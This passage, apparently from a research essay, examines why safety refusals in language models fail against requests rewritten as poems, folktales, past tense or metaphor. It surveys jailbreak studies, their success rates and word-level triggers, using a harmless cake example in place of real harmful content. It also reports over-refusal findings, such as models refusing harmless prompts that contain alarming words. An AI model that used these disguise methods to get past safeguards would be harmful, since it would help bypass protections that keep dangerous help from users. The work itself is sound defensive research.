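The repair worked even on requests that the model had not seen in training, as the coverage explanation seems to predict. But the experiment did not include a comparison model trained on 394 extra refusals of present-tense requests. Refusals of harmless requests also rose, which suggests that the training made the model more likely to refuse in general. That alone would have reduced unsafe answers to past-tense requests. The 2% mixture is the best evidence for a specific repair, because it cut unsafe answers by 50 points and raised mistaken refusals by only three.

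Success on held-out requests is also limited evidence of what a model has learned. *When Safety Becomes An Outlier* (2026) describes an experiment in which Llama-3-8B learned to give a fixed refusal to harmful prompts. Within about 100 training steps, it gave the refusal almost perfectly, both to its training prompts and to others from the same collection. It learned just as quickly when the fixed reply was an unrelated piece of text. So a model can quickly learn to give a certain reply to a certain kind of prompt without grasping why. If the training prompts are all harmful and all in verse, it might attach the reply to the harm, the verse or both.

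Gupta, Shah and Zhang (2026), in *Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning*, show what happens when a model learns to refuse largely on the basis of a prompt's form. They trained two small Llama models on the disguised harmful prompts that the models had handled worst, paired with safe replies. Unsafe answers to prompts from the WildJailbreak collection fell from 11.5% and 20.1% to between 1% and 3%, but refusals of harmless prompts that merely looked like jailbreaks rose from 14–22% to 74–94%. When they added an equal number of such harmless prompts to the training data, these refusals fell to 30–51% for the larger model and 52–72% for the smaller one, while unsafe answers rose by 2 to 6 points.

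The cake developer's model would then stop explaining cakes in verse but would also refuse a sonnet about bread. An experimenter who tested only harmful poems would miss the second problem and consider the model fully fixed. Claude Haiku 4.5 may have the same problem. It gave fewer unsafe answers to converted poems than to prose, which may be because it recognises harm very well in verse or because it is wary of odd poems. The poetry study included no harmless poems, so its results cannot distinguish between these explanations.

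### Does the repair spread?

No published experiment seems to have trained a model to refuse harmful requests in verse and then tested it on tales or scripts. That would be the most direct test of the coverage explanation, and it would not be especially hard to run on an open model. It would need a control model trained on the same number of extra refusals of prose requests, plus harmless requests written as poems and tales to check whether the model had started refusing anything in a literary form.

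The nearest substitute is another experiment by Xiao and colleagues, who fine-tuned three models on 10,000 harmless requests for poems. This made the models less safe on harmful requests for poems. They then compared ordinary safety examples with safety examples that also asked for a poem, and needed only 50 of the latter. The table gives the change in unsafe answers to harmful poem requests, in percentage points, relative to each model before fine-tuning.

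| Model | No safety examples | Ordinary safety examples | Poem-style safety examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | +29.1 | +8.0 | −5.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | +39.4 | +16.6 | −1.5 |
| Gemma 3 12B | +28.2 | +19.4 | −0.6 |

Safety examples in the matching style undid all the damage in every case, while ordinary ones undid roughly a third of it in Gemma and almost three quarters in Qwen. The benefit of ordinary examples therefore carries over to requests for poems, but only partly. It carried over more fully to requests for lists. On those, Llama ended up 3.2 points safer than before fine-tuning with ordinary safety examples and 3.6 points safer with list-style ones, which is practically the same.

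Xiao and colleagues also report that their method protects a model in styles absent from its training. They fine-tuned Llama on legal-style requests and averaged the results over six styles. Without safety examples, unsafe answers rose by 56.3 points. With legal-style safety examples, they ended 1.5 points below the starting level. This is limited evidence that the protection transfers to new styles, because ordinary safety examples did nearly as well, at 0.9 points below, and the average includes the legal style itself. In a second run, on news stories, the average rose by only 1.6 points without any safety examples, so there was little for them to repair.

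The legal-style result counts against a strict version of the coverage explanation, in which each form needs its own refusal examples. Ordinary examples were enough to protect the model across all six styles taken together. But these experiments repaired a model that used to refuse and had lost that behavior during fine-tuning. Restoring refusals may be easier than extending them to a form in which the model never refused.

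The best hint from a commercial model comes from an older one, Claude v1.3. Wei and colleagues cite evidence that Anthropic trained it to refuse harmful role play, the closest thing to a script in these studies. Every role-play jailbreak they tried on it failed, including one that worked on GPT-4 for 75% of the prompts. The protection did not extend to requests encoded in Base64, or to prompts that buried the harmful request among unrelated ones, which succeeded 47% of the time. The last column of the toy table shows the same pattern. Claude also refused a harmless request inside the same role play, so here too the model may have learned to refuse the form itself.

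### Why developers differ

If coverage is the cause, the large differences in vulnerability between developers' models should reflect differences in their safety data. Anthropic and OpenAI would have trained on more varied harmful requests than DeepSeek, Google and Qwen did. Some of the results fit this explanation. In the poetry study, Bisconti and colleagues found that a model's developer predicted its vulnerability better than its size did, as one would expect if a company reuses its safety data across models.

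The folktale results also fit this explanation. Anthropic's models averaged 30% unsafe answers on the curated poems and 47.5% on the tales that Bisconti and colleagues wrote for their later study. Google's models averaged 88% on the poems and 87% on the tales. If a developer's safety data included verse but no requests to analyse a story, its models would show Anthropic's pattern. But the analytical task included with the tales could also explain Anthropic's higher rate on them.

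Factors other than data could also explain the differences between these companies. Some models reason before they answer, which gives them a chance to work out the request in a poem. Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 gave unsafe answers to 64.7% of the converted poems, while the reasoning version, Kimi K2 Thinking, did so for 39.0%. Their rates on prose were close, at 6.8% and 5.3%. This is one of the few comparisons within a model family, and it suggests that reasoning helps, although the two versions may also differ in their safety training. Reasoning is clearly not sufficient, since DeepSeek-R1 also reasons before answering and gave unsafe answers to 67.6% of the poems.

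A developer may also add a filter, a separate program that blocks suspicious prompts before they reach the model. Andriushchenko and Flammarion encountered one when they tested the o1 models. It blocked 78% of the present-tense requests and 27% of the past-tense ones. A filter like this can make a model look safer than it is, and it can also fail to cover some ways of phrasing a request.

Bisconti and colleagues kept the default safety settings and did not examine filters, so filters could explain some of the low rates. OpenAI's open-weight models offer a partial check, because OpenAI cannot put a filter in front of a model that other people run. One of them, gpt-oss-120b, did almost as well as GPT-5 on the converted poems, so a low rate is possible without OpenAI's filter. Another, gpt-oss-20b, did much worse.

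None of the developers with low rates has published its safety data, so the claim that their data are broader remains a reasonable guess. The main support for that guess is the difference in results between developers, so that difference cannot also count as evidence for the coverage explanation.

### Measuring distance before the model fails

The explanation as a whole may be circular in the same way. Bisconti and colleagues conclude from the poetry results that verse moves a request outside the distribution on which developers trained refusals. Galisai and colleagues describe their five genres as rhetorically unfamiliar and attribute the failures to weak generalization. Neither team measured how far its prompts were from any safety data. Their only evidence for that distance is that the models failed to refuse, which is the result the distance is supposed to explain.

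The toy model shows how little this explains. With *p* kept at 0.1, we can choose *s* to fit any result below 93% exactly. Matching the 43% average for the converted poems places verse 0.9 units from the nearest refusal, and matching Claude Haiku 4.5's rate of 0.6% places it 0.01 units away.

How different two requests look to a reader is a poor guide to whether a model will refuse both, so this has to be measured. Andriushchenko and Flammarion point out that refusal training tends to carry over from one language to another but not from the present tense to the past, even though translating a sentence into Japanese would ordinarily seem a much bigger change than putting it in the past tense. The carry-over between languages also has limits. In *The Structural Safety Generalization Problem*, Broomfield, Gibbs and colleagues found new weaknesses using translation.

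One way round the problem is to test forms that were almost certainly absent from the safety data. In *When Safety Alignment Fails to Generalize*, Long, Peng and colleagues rewrite requests using language games, some of them newly invented, which change the surface of a sentence but leave its meaning recoverable. They conclude that safety training often fails to generalize beyond the linguistic formats it included. Because the invented games were new, researchers do not have to infer from the failure that the training data lacked examples of them. They cannot be as sure about verse, because any developer might have included some.

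Another way to test this explanation is to count the harmful requests written as verse, scripts or stories in Olmo 3's public safety collections, and the harmless ones in the rest of its post-training data. A researcher could then use those counts to predict which forms the model will fail to refuse. No one appears to have done this. The closest work is Xiao and colleagues' word-pair comparison on the earlier OLMo models, which linked failure to familiar styles.

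The five genres would make a good test of the coverage explanation, because theological debates weakened refusals much more than stream-of-consciousness memoirs did. If the debates were further from a model's refusal examples than the memoirs were, or surrounded by more harmless examples, the explanation would have predicted a result it was not designed to fit. If the memoirs were further away, the explanation would need to account for why models refused them more often.

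## Explanation two: refusals depend on particular words

According to the wording explanation, refusal training on prose taught models to react more to the vocabulary of harmful requests than to what the user is asking for, and verse tends to replace that vocabulary. Adding harmful poems to the safety data would help less than a developer might hope if the model learned to recognise them in a similar way, by a handful of words, because the next poem could leave those words out.

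### Learning the word instead of the request

Researchers call this kind of failure shortcut learning. Training favours any rule that gives the right answers on the training examples, and the easiest such rule may not be the one the developer intended. *Refuse without Refusal* (Kim and Kim, 2026) cites a case from natural language inference, the task of judging whether one sentence follows from another. Models can do well at this task by relying on cues such as negation instead of the meaning of the two sentences.

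Suppose the cake developer's safety data contains 1,000 requests for cake recipes, and 980 of them include "cake", "bake" or "flour". A model that refuses whenever one of those words appears will correctly refuse 98% of the requests, so only the other 20 can train it to recognize what a cake recipe is. Harmless requests could correct this shortcut, but only if enough of them contain the same words. For example, a developer who never included a question about mud caked on boots will not find out that the model refuses it.

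Public collections of harmful prompts would make such a shortcut easy to learn. Golchin and Wetter (2026), in *Intent Laundering*, examined two of the most widely used, AdvBench and HarmBench, and found that they repeat the same alarming words and phrases. Some of the phrases, such as "without getting caught", contain only innocent words. By one measure of similarity, only about 11% of AdvBench's 520 prompts were unique, compared with nearly 94% of an equally large sample of maths problems. AdvBench and HarmBench are mainly test sets, so they are indirect evidence about training data. Golchin and Wetter think developers' private data is probably repetitive in the same way, but they could not check.

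The wording explanation concerns the cue that the model came to rely on, whereas the coverage explanation concerns the forms that the safety data left out. The wording explanation could be right even if the data included thousands of poems, because if every poem named the cake, the model could still learn to rely on the name. To fix this, the developer would need harmful requests that avoid the usual words and harmless requests that use them, rather than more genres.

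### What the explanation predicts

The two explanations make different predictions once we vary form and wording separately.

| | Hazardous terms kept | Hazardous terms replaced |
|---|---|---|
| **Prose** | A plain request for a cake recipe. Both explanations predict refusal. | A plain request for "the tall sweet thing with candles". Wording predicts an answer, coverage a refusal. |
| **Verse** | A rhymed request that names the cake and the flour. Wording predicts refusal, coverage an answer. | A rhymed request about a soft tower. Both explanations predict an answer. |

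Real models would refuse more or less often, rather than always or never. Still, the table shows why the main result on poetry cannot decide between the two explanations. The converted poems both disguised the requests and put them in verse, so the 2025 study in effect compared the top-left cell with the bottom-right one. The two explanations agree on both of those cells.

### Taking poems apart

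Sorokoletova and colleagues came closest to filling in the other cells. Their paper mostly analyses attention inside Qwen3-14B, but it also includes an ablation study, in which researchers remove one part of something to see what difference that makes. The team sorted poetic devices into three levels, following the literary theorist Yury Lotman. The first covers sound, vocabulary and syntax, the second rhyme, metre and stanza form, and the third imagery.

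They took 30 pairs of poems and prose requests from their main dataset. They removed each device from poems that the model had answered unsafely and added it to prose requests that the model had refused. They then tested groups and combinations of devices, such as rhyme together with syntax. They counted a device as a cause only if changing it consistently changed the safety label.

No single device met that standard. On average, changing one device changed the label about 16% of the time in each direction (roughly 5 times in 30). Removing the rhyme scheme led the model to refuse 5 of the 30 poems. Adding rhyme to the prose led it to answer 7 of the 30 requests it had refused.

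Sorokoletova and colleagues attribute those seven to the loss of words that models typically refuse, not to rhyme. They had to replace those words with synonyms to make the lines rhyme, so their test of rhyme unintentionally tested wording as well.

So they tested wording directly. In one version they moved the explicit harmful terms from the prose into the poems. In another they substituted fairly neutral terms. Only the exchange of explicit terms changed the safety labels in a way they considered causal. This is the most direct support for the wording explanation from literary prompts, since the poems became less effective and the prose more effective without either changing form. They give no counts, however, so "consistently" could mean 12 pairs out of 30 or 28.

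The reported counts are too small to rank the devices. If 5 of 30 poems change, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 7% to 34%, and for 7 of 30 the range is about 12% to 41%. The counts also imply that the sample included only pairs in which the poem had succeeded and the prose version had failed, although the model answered only 47% of the converted poems unsafely overall. A sample chosen that way will include borderline prompts for which almost any edit could make the model refuse again. The study reports no control that reworded poems but kept every device, so the 16% might simply be the rate at which any rewording changes this model's response.

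This objection applies less to the exchange of terms, because neutral substitutions did not have the same effect. But a poem that names its subject is also easier to understand. If putting "cake" back into the verse restores the refusal, the word itself may trigger it, or the word may make clear that the "soft tower" is a cake. The harm-salience explanation predicts the same result. These results also come from a single open model of moderate size, with its reasoning mode switched off.

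### Replacing words in prose

Experiments without verse can fill in the top-right cell on a larger scale. Golchin and Wetter report the largest effect. They rewrote harmful prompts to avoid alarming language and sent both versions to ten models, including Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 3.7. The average attack success rate rose from about 4% to about 88% on AdvBench, and from about 11% to 79% on HarmBench. But the rewriting also changed the frame, because it moved many requests from the real world into invented settings such as games. The results would nearly settle the matter if only the wording had changed, but the 84-point rise on AdvBench is the combined effect of both changes.

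*Which Words a Model Fears* (Zhang, Zandsalimy and Sushmita, 2026) tested a much smaller edit, replacing a single word in each prompt with a synonym that had no association with harm. The tests used eight open models of up to 27 billion parameters. In harmless prompts that the models had refused, replacing the word most responsible for the refusal lowered refusal rates by 3 to 28 percentage points, depending on the model. Replacing a word with little influence changed the rates by at most 2 points.

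The same kind of edit lowered refusal of harmful prompts by 8 to 23 points. This is strong evidence that wording matters, because the prompts stayed in prose and nothing else in them changed. For about a quarter of the harmful prompts, though, no synonym kept the meaning without the association. Verse may be able to remove words that ordinary paraphrase cannot, because a metaphor doesn't have to be a synonym. For example, English has no innocent synonym for "cake", but a poet can call a cake a tower.

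Refusal rates fell by 0.08 to 0.23, but the harmfulness of the answers, as scored by a separate classifier, rose by at most 0.04. The models may have answered cautiously, or the gentler word may have made the request itself gentler. Language models checked that the synonyms preserved the meaning, but no person did. The poetry studies counted unsafe answers, and by that measure the effect of a one-word change would have looked minor.

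Zhang and colleagues also added unrelated harmful words to prompts. On prompts that all eight models had answered, one such word at the end raised refusal rates by 10 to 49 points. One model could usually identify the stray word when asked in a separate chat, but the models may still have misread the requests rather than reacted to the word alone. When the team added the most refused words to harmless prompts, nearly 99% of the resulting refusals treated the word as part of the request. For example, a model that refuses requests for cake may read "How do I polish a table? Cake" as asking for a cake as well. The synonym experiments are better evidence because they leave less room for such misreadings.

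The main opposing evidence comes from Kwon's *Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (2026). Kwon ran his own two-by-two test to separate harm from alarming vocabulary, using a keyword list fixed in advance. The first model was tested on 120 prompts per cell. The table gives the share of prompts refused.

| Model | Harmful, with trigger words | Harmful, without them | Harmless, with trigger words |
|---|---|---|---|
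| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 100% | 100% | 59% |
| SmolLM2-1.7B | 66% | 59% | 12% |

Qwen2.5-1.5B refused every harmful prompt, with or without trigger words, so its results could not show an effect. SmolLM2's results are more informative. It refused only 7 points less often without trigger words, while the difference between harmful and harmless prompts was far larger. Kwon concludes that refusal depends mainly on whether a prompt is harmful, and that trigger words have a real but secondary effect.

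His design may understate that effect. He sorted existing prompts by whether they contained words from his list, rather than editing prompts to remove those words. The harmful prompts without trigger words came from AdvBench and still asked for harmful things openly. They may also have contained the stock phrases that Golchin and Wetter found throughout that collection. If his list omitted "without getting caught", for example, a model that had learned to react to that phrase would appear to understand harm. Both models are also very small by current standards. Even so, the results do not fit a strict version of the wording explanation, in which a model relies only on a few hazardous terms.

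### Refusing harmless requests that sound dangerous

If models rely on particular words, they should also refuse harmless requests that contain words associated with harm, and they do. XSTest, a standard set of such requests, includes a question about how to kill a Python process, which means stopping a computer program. Researchers call refusals of such requests false refusals or over-refusal. Genres missing from safety training cannot explain them, because the questions are in ordinary prose, the form that safety training covers best.

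Kim and Kim showed in September 2026 how training can produce the error. They fine-tuned four small base models, with no earlier instruction tuning, on 1,024 ordinary instructions and 256 harmful requests with safe responses. In one version of the training data, the safe responses opened with a stock apology and refusal and then gave a reason. In the other, they gave only the reason. Llama-3.1-8B answered 39% of XSTest's harmless questions after training on the full responses and 71% after training on reasons alone. It answered 2% of AdvBench's harmful requests in both cases, but on a second harmful set the rate rose from 2% to 6% with reasons alone.

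In the model trained with stock refusals, the part of a harmless prompt that most influenced the response was a risky-sounding word in 48 of 79 prompts and an uninformative word in another 24. In the model trained on reasons alone, it was a meaningful part of the question in 78 of 79. A stock refusal is the same whatever the user asked, so training on it does little to teach the model to identify what was wrong with the request.

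In a further experiment, Kim and Kim tied refusal to the words "drug", "kill", "money", "steal" and "shoot". They trained five models, one for each word, on the same 256 harmful requests, and added the stock refusal only to the 51 or so responses whose requests contained that model's word. Each model then answered fewer harmless questions containing its own word than the other four models did. The "shoot" model answered 72% of harmless questions about shooting (photographs, for example), against 88% to 90% for the others. For "kill" the figures were 76% against 80% to 86%, a difference of only a few questions, since there were 50 for each word. This is good causal evidence that refusal training can attach refusal to a word. The attachment was fairly weak, though, and the models still answered most of the questions in four of the five groups.

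Harmless wording can also trigger a refusal. In *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026) removed the harmful part of harmful training requests, leaving the ordinary activity and the phrasing around it. A version of Llama 3 with its refusals removed refused 4% of these cleaned requests. After training on the harmful originals mixed with ordinary requests, it refused 71%. When Xue and colleagues paraphrased the cleaned requests to be less like the originals, the rate fell to 45%.

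This complicates the table of predictions. Literal verse keeps "cake" and "flour" but probably loses "can you help me" and "explain the steps to". If the model has learned to refuse partly because of those phrases, literal verse could succeed because it drops them, even though it keeps every hazardous term. A fair test would also have to keep the familiar phrasing, which is difficult in a poem.

Some false refusals do not depend so closely on wording. *LLMs Prompted for Legal Context Refuse More*, published in October 2026, found that small models refused more often when a prompt invoked the authority of a lawyer or a supreme court. In a check with paraphrased claims of authority, Llama gave 11 and 12 refusals out of 200 for the two wordings of the lawyer's claim, and another model, Apertus, gave more for the paraphrase (57 against 34). The models seem to have reacted to the claim itself,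 though any paraphrase of it probably still contains legal vocabulary.

Models also vary widely in how often they make this mistake. *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026) audited 21 open models and found false-refusal rates from 0.26% to 40.70% on one benchmark. One older Llama model refused to respond to a user who expressed pride in being Jewish. Across the 21 models, the rate of false refusals was almost unrelated to the rate of harmful answers. Airavata-7B had the highest false-refusal rate but still answered 11.7% of harmful prompts unsafely, while Qwen-2.5-7B refused only 0.80% of harmless prompts and answered 0.16% of harmful ones unsafely.

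That last result fits poorly with the wording explanation. A model that relies heavily on alarming words to decide what to refuse should refuse many harmless questions and also comply with harmful requests rewritten as poems. Qwen-2.5-7B hardly ever refused the harmless questions, yet newer Qwen models were among the most vulnerable to the converted poems. This comparison is weak because the models and measurement methods differ. On XSTest's harmless questions, Al Hasan and Biswas report a refusal rate of 0.44% for the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5, while Kwon reports 59% for the 1.5-billion version. Most of the models in the audit are also old, and none is closed. Nobody appears to have measured false refusals and vulnerability to poems in the same set of current models, which would be a useful and inexpensive test.

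### When the hazardous words stay in place

Some prompts weaken refusals without removing any incriminating vocabulary. Putting a request in the past tense usually leaves the hazardous words in place, as did the style instructions that Xiao and colleagues added to harmful requests. Zhang and colleagues found that, in one of their models, the single words that most reduced refusal named literary or playful styles, such as "poetic." Adding one such word to a harmful prompt, with the rest unchanged, lowered refusal by about 19 points on average, and the model answered in that style. Although a single word produces this effect, it does so by specifying a style.

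The folktale results are another difficulty for this explanation. Bisconti and colleagues embedded the harmful technical content in each story, and models still gave unsafe answers 71.3% of the time on average, though that figure may cover only the ten most effective tales. The rate was lower for tales about weapons of mass destruction (51.5%) than for those about manipulation (95%), and the researchers suggest that manipulation blends into a story more easily than technical procedures do. That would fit the wording explanation, since a plot can describe deception in everyday language. But the rate for tales about cyber-offence, which also involves technical terms, was 89.7%. The stories are unpublished, so we can't count the hazardous words that remained, and the analytical task may also have weakened refusals regardless of vocabulary.

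Sorokoletova and colleagues also think that vocabulary is only part of the cause. They conclude that harmful poems work by combining softer, often metaphorical words with many stylistic oddities, none of which is essential. In the one detailed example they give of stripping a poem of its features, the model kept answering after they removed several metrical devices and refused only when nearly all the poetic features were gone. In their other versions of the same poem, adding or removing purely figurative language did not change the safety label.

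Measuring how much each part contributes would require counts for all four cells of the table. For Qwen3-14B, we know only that about 10% of answers were unsafe for plain prose and about 47% for disguised verse. Suppose disguised prose and literal verse each gave 20%. Wording and form would then each add 10 points, and their combination would add the remaining 17. If disguised prose instead reached 45%, the wording explanation would account for nearly the whole effect in this model.

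## Explanation three: metaphor makes a request look less harmful

Even if disguised prose did get through that often, the missing words might not be why, because a disguise also changes what a request seems to be about. According to the harm-salience explanation, a model refuses when its internal estimate of harm is high enough, and figurative language keeps that estimate low.

Most of the lines in the metaphorical cake poem are about towers, rooms and heat, which the developer has not forbidden. The few hints of baking raise the estimate a little, but not enough to trigger a refusal, so the model follows the instruction in the last line.

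Unlike the wording explanation, this one predicts that a model will refuse a plain request for "the tall sweet thing with candles", because the meaning is obvious even without the forbidden words.

### The comprehension puzzle

To give a cake recipe, the model has to work out that the tower is a cake. Why doesn't it refuse once it has worked that out? A model that took the poem to be about architecture would give advice on foundations, and the judges would mark that answer safe.

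The explanation can still be correct despite this objection if answering takes less understanding than refusing. Let *r* be how strongly the model represents the real meaning of the request, from 0 to 1. Suppose the model can give a usable answer once *r* reaches 0.3 but refuses only once *r* reaches 0.8. It will then give unsafe answers when *r* is at least 0.3 but below 0.8. The table uses invented values for a weak reader and a strong one.

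| Version of the cake request | *r*, weak reader | Reply | *r*, strong reader | Reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Literal verse | 0.85 | Refusal | 0.95 | Refusal |
| Light metaphor | 0.6 | Recipe | 0.85 | Refusal |
| Heavy metaphor | 0.2 | Advice on towers | 0.5 | Recipe |
| Obscure riddle | 0.05 | Confusion | 0.2 | Advice on towers |

If this explanation is right, literal verse should fail to get past refusals because it names the harmful subject directly. More metaphor should lead to fewer refusals, although unsafe answers should become rarer again once the poem is too obscure for the model to follow. The model's internal estimate of harm should also be lower for poems that succeed than for poems it refuses. Researchers could check this by measuring a harmfulness direction in the model's activations.

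Nobody has tested literal versions of the converted poems, but two results suggest that style can weaken refusals without metaphor. Unsafe answers became more common when Xiao and colleagues simply asked for the answer as a poem, and bureaucratic prose, which usually contains little imagery, also got past many refusals. Metaphor may still add to the effect.

### Meaning that arrives too late

One possible reason that answering takes less understanding than refusing is that the model commits to answering before it has interpreted the metaphor. Yona, Sarid and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Representation Hijacking*, found something similar in an attack that makes a harmless word stand for a harmful one. They decoded the word's meaning at each of Llama-3-8B's 32 layers, averaging over 29 requests that the model had failed to refuse. The harmless meaning dominated in the early layers and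 the harmful one in the later layers. At layer 12, where the refusal direction is most effective in this model, the harmless meaning was still dominant. They compare this to a software bug in which a program checks something and then uses it after it has changed.

Yona and colleagues offer this as a hypothesis; they did not make the harmful meaning appear earlier to see whether refusals returned. Also, the layer where researchers can best control refusal by intervening may not be the layer that normally determines whether the model refuses. In *SafeDepth* (2026), a probe at layer 16 scored a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one about 95% of the time. Yet in one case, a change at layer 21 still determined whether the model refused to write a fake news report. If the outcome can change that late, a harmful meaning that emerges in the middle layers could still affect it.

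Timing also can't explain why a model would finish the recipe. It writes one token at a time, and each token depends on the ones before it, so once it has written "flour" the subject is no longer hidden. In one example from Yona and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 4 answered a disguised request in full and then added that it could not provide such instructions. That could well be late recognition, but when a model never objects, something else must explain why it continues.

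Models can decode familiar figurative language in their early layers. Oh, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Tug-of-war between idioms' figurative and literal interpretations in LLMs*, gave a small Llama model sentences such as "He would kick the bucket because he was so". They disabled one component at a time and measured how the probabilities changed for words that fit dying, such as "old", and words that fit kicking a container, such as "angry". Disabling attention in the second layer lowered the probability of the figurative continuations by 0.30 and raised that of the literal ones by 0.16. Disabling components beyond the first few layers had almost no effect. Three other models also retrieved the figurative meaning in early layers.

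But "kick the bucket" is a stock phrase that probably appears thousands of times in a model's training data. A model has to infer from context that a tower stands for a cake in one particular poem, which may take more layers. The idiom results therefore rule out a general delay in understanding figurative language, but not a delay for new metaphors.

### Recognising harm and answering anyway

Alternatively, the model may recover the real meaning in time but give it too little weight. Oh and colleagues found that the literal and figurative readings of an idiom both remain available and reach the output by partly separate routes. A model might therefore represent the poem as being about both a tower and a cake.

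Yona and colleagues suggest a similar mixture as their alternative hypothesis, in which the harmful meaning may be strong enough to shape the answer but too weak to trigger a refusal, as in the two-threshold table. Their results for Google's Gemma 3 models fit this hypothesis. The smallest models mostly failed to understand the disguised word. Larger ones understood it and answered, but refused more often when the context gave more evidence of its real meaning.

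A model can recognize that a request is harmful and still answer it, even when the harm is open. *What the model knows but does not say* (2026) tracked a medical model's reactions by putting its internal states into words. While the model was still reading, a safety concern appeared for 11 of 14 requests that it later refused and for none of 20 harmless ones. The concern also appeared for six harmful requests that the model answered.

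*Question, Then Affirm* (2026) examined prompts that question a proposition before affirming it, and so endorse the same thing as a plain statement. It selected 13 cases in which the model refused the plain statement but not the roundabout version. Adding the difference in the model's internal state between the two versions back into the model restored refusal in 12 of the 13.

Both results show that a model can understand a request and still not refuse it. This supports the harm-salience explanation less than it may seem, because that explanation requires the model's estimate of harm to be low. The medical model showed the same kinds of concern about the requests it answered as about those it refused. For the requests it answered, that concern did not lead to refusal, which a learned licence or a competing objective could explain just as well. The samples are small, though, and neither experiment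 used metaphor to hide the harm.

### Answers that only look harmful

The puzzle would be smaller if many of the "unsafe" answers were too vague to be useful, because the model could have written them without fully understanding the poem. The judges in the poetry study had to mark an answer unsafe if it contained "affirmative or compliant engagement with a harmful request". A compliant reply with little content could meet that test. According to *Fast Multi-dimensional Refusal Subspaces via RFM-AGOP* (2026), small models very often accept a request and then give useless information, and even people find such answers nearly impossible to classify. That paper's two judges agreed 84% of the time.

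Vague answers probably don't account for most of the effect, since Bisconti and colleagues counted general remarks about a poem's imagery as safe. One of the two sample unsafe answers they print names a nuclear material and starts to describe its production. For the folktales, they left compliant engagement off their list of criteria, and the rate of unsafe answers was still high. The comparison between poems and folktales is imperfect because each tale already contained the harmful procedure, so the model had much less to decode.

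A more direct check would be to ask each model to restate the poems as plain requests. If a model could restate nearly all the poems it had answered unsafely, vagueness and poor comprehension would be unlikely explanations. None of the studies of poems or tales reports such a test.

### How models represent metaphor

Metaphor can lower a model's estimate of harm only if the model processes it differently from literal language. Two recent studies tested for that difference and reached conclusions that appear to conflict.

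In *The Geometry of Metaphor*, Li, Andersen and Lewis (2026) asked seven models to label short sentences, such as "The welcome is warm", as literal or metaphoric. They then looked for a small set of directions in the models' activations that carried this distinction. When they replaced a sentence's values along those directions with values from a sentence of the other kind, the label flipped in 64% to 84% of new cases, depending on the model.

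The same directions somewhat affected free text. When asked what "icy" meant in a sentence about an icy pavement, Llama 3.1 8B answered "extremely cold and slippery". With its activations pushed towards metaphor, it answered "extremely cold and unfriendly". Such pushes turned literal explanations into metaphorical ones only 12% to 52% of the time, depending on the model and method. Li and colleagues conclude that the models have, at least in part, a general concept of metaphor.

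*Contrastive Projection* (Tuomi, 2026) found no such general feature. Tuomi compared literal and metaphorical uses of "cold", "sharp", "bright" and "heavy", such as cold ice and a cold reception, in Phi-2, a 2.7-billion-parameter model. For each word, he found a direction separating the two uses. He then added the literal direction for "cold" to a sentence about the sharp tone of a review. A general switch from figurative to literal would have made the model write about literal sharpness, but it continued with "below zero". Tuomi concludes that the model has separate mappings from one subject to another, such as from temperature to emotion.

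The difference may come from the tasks. Li and colleagues asked their models to classify sentences as metaphoric, which calls for a general judgement, and they acknowledge that the concept they found may be adapted to that task. Tuomi's model only had to continue a text. A poem asking for a recipe is closer to Tuomi's set-up, since nobody asks the model whether the poem is metaphorical. But Tuomi's evidence comes from four words in one small model, which is a narrow basis for a general conclusion, and Li and colleagues left out poems to keep their sentences simple.

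The two findings imply different versions of the harm-salience explanation. If models have a general signal for metaphor, that signal might lower the model's estimate of harm whatever the poem is about. Researchers could test this by strengthening the signal while a model reads a plain harmful request and checking whether it refuses less often. If the mappings are separate, the choice of image should matter more. A poem that calls the cake a tower should then be refused less often than one that calls it smuggled treasure, because smuggling has suspicious associations.

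Some evidence suggests that the choice of metaphor matters. *Metaphors are a Source of Cross-Domain Misalignment of Large Reasoning Models* (2026) gives an example in which a model recommended harsher policies when the prompt described a problem as a beast rather than a virus. The two metaphors also activated different concepts inside the model. None of these studies measured how metaphor changes a model's estimate of harm.

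### Self-harm posts that probes missed

A study of social media posts comes closer to doing that. In *Analysing Self-Harm Representations in Language Models*, Espinosa-Anke and Perez-Almendros (2026) trained linear probes on the activations of four models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters to distinguish posts about self-harm from other posts. On one collection, the probes scored a random self-harm post above a random control post 92% to 97% of the time. On the other, the figure was only 70% to 82%. Espinosa-Anke and Perez-Almendros attribute the gap to differences between the collections, such as more figurative language in the harder one.

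In the harder collection, most of the self-harm posts that the probes missed used figurative language, had a legal or news context, or referred to pop culture. This fits the idea that metaphor makes harm less visible inside a model, but the probes may still have caught most posts of these kinds. For example, suppose 100 of the 200 self-harm posts were of these kinds. If the probes missed 50 posts in total, including 35 of these, they would still have caught the other 65. The study does not give the counts needed to check this.

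Legal and news posts also tend to be literal, so metaphor can't explain why the probes missed them. Like the figurative posts, they may not sound like a person in distress. The probes also raised false alarms on mental health campaigns and descriptions of other people's crises, which suggests that they relied partly on vocabulary.

The signal was clearest in the last or second-to-last layer of every model. This may not mean that models recognize harmful requests too late, because the probes measured whether a topic was present in posts that didn't ask the model for anything. A model may represent a harmful request differently and in an earlier layer, as the layer-16 result in *SafeDepth* suggests.

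### Adding and removing imagery

Sorokoletova and colleagues analyzed one poem in detail, which provides a small test of the prediction that more metaphor means fewer refusals. Qwen3-14B answered the poem unsafely both when they added a paragraph of figurative language and when they cut some out.

We can learn little from the version with extra imagery, because the model was already answering and could not become any less likely to refuse in a single reply. The version with less imagery is more informative, because if imagery had been lowering the model's estimate of harm, removing some of it should have brought the model closer to refusing, although the change might have been too small to show.

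These edits removed purely figurative passages, which may work differently from metaphors that replace the name of the harmful thing. In the cake poem, a stanza about moonlight on the bakery roof would be decoration, while the tower stands for the cake. Removing the moonlight would leave the cake just as well hidden. That may be why the model still answered a stripped-down version that kept some of its metaphors. The result counts against the idea that innocent imagery dilutes a harmful request, but not against the idea that a substituted image conceals it.

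Substituting an image also removes the incriminating word, so this surviving version of the explanation is hard to distinguish from the wording explanation. One poem tested on one model is not enough to separate them. That would take a set of poems that all avoid the word "cake" but vary in how obvious the cake is. If models refused the obvious poems and answered the obscure ones, that would show that meaning matters as well as vocabulary.

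### Why smaller models might resist poems

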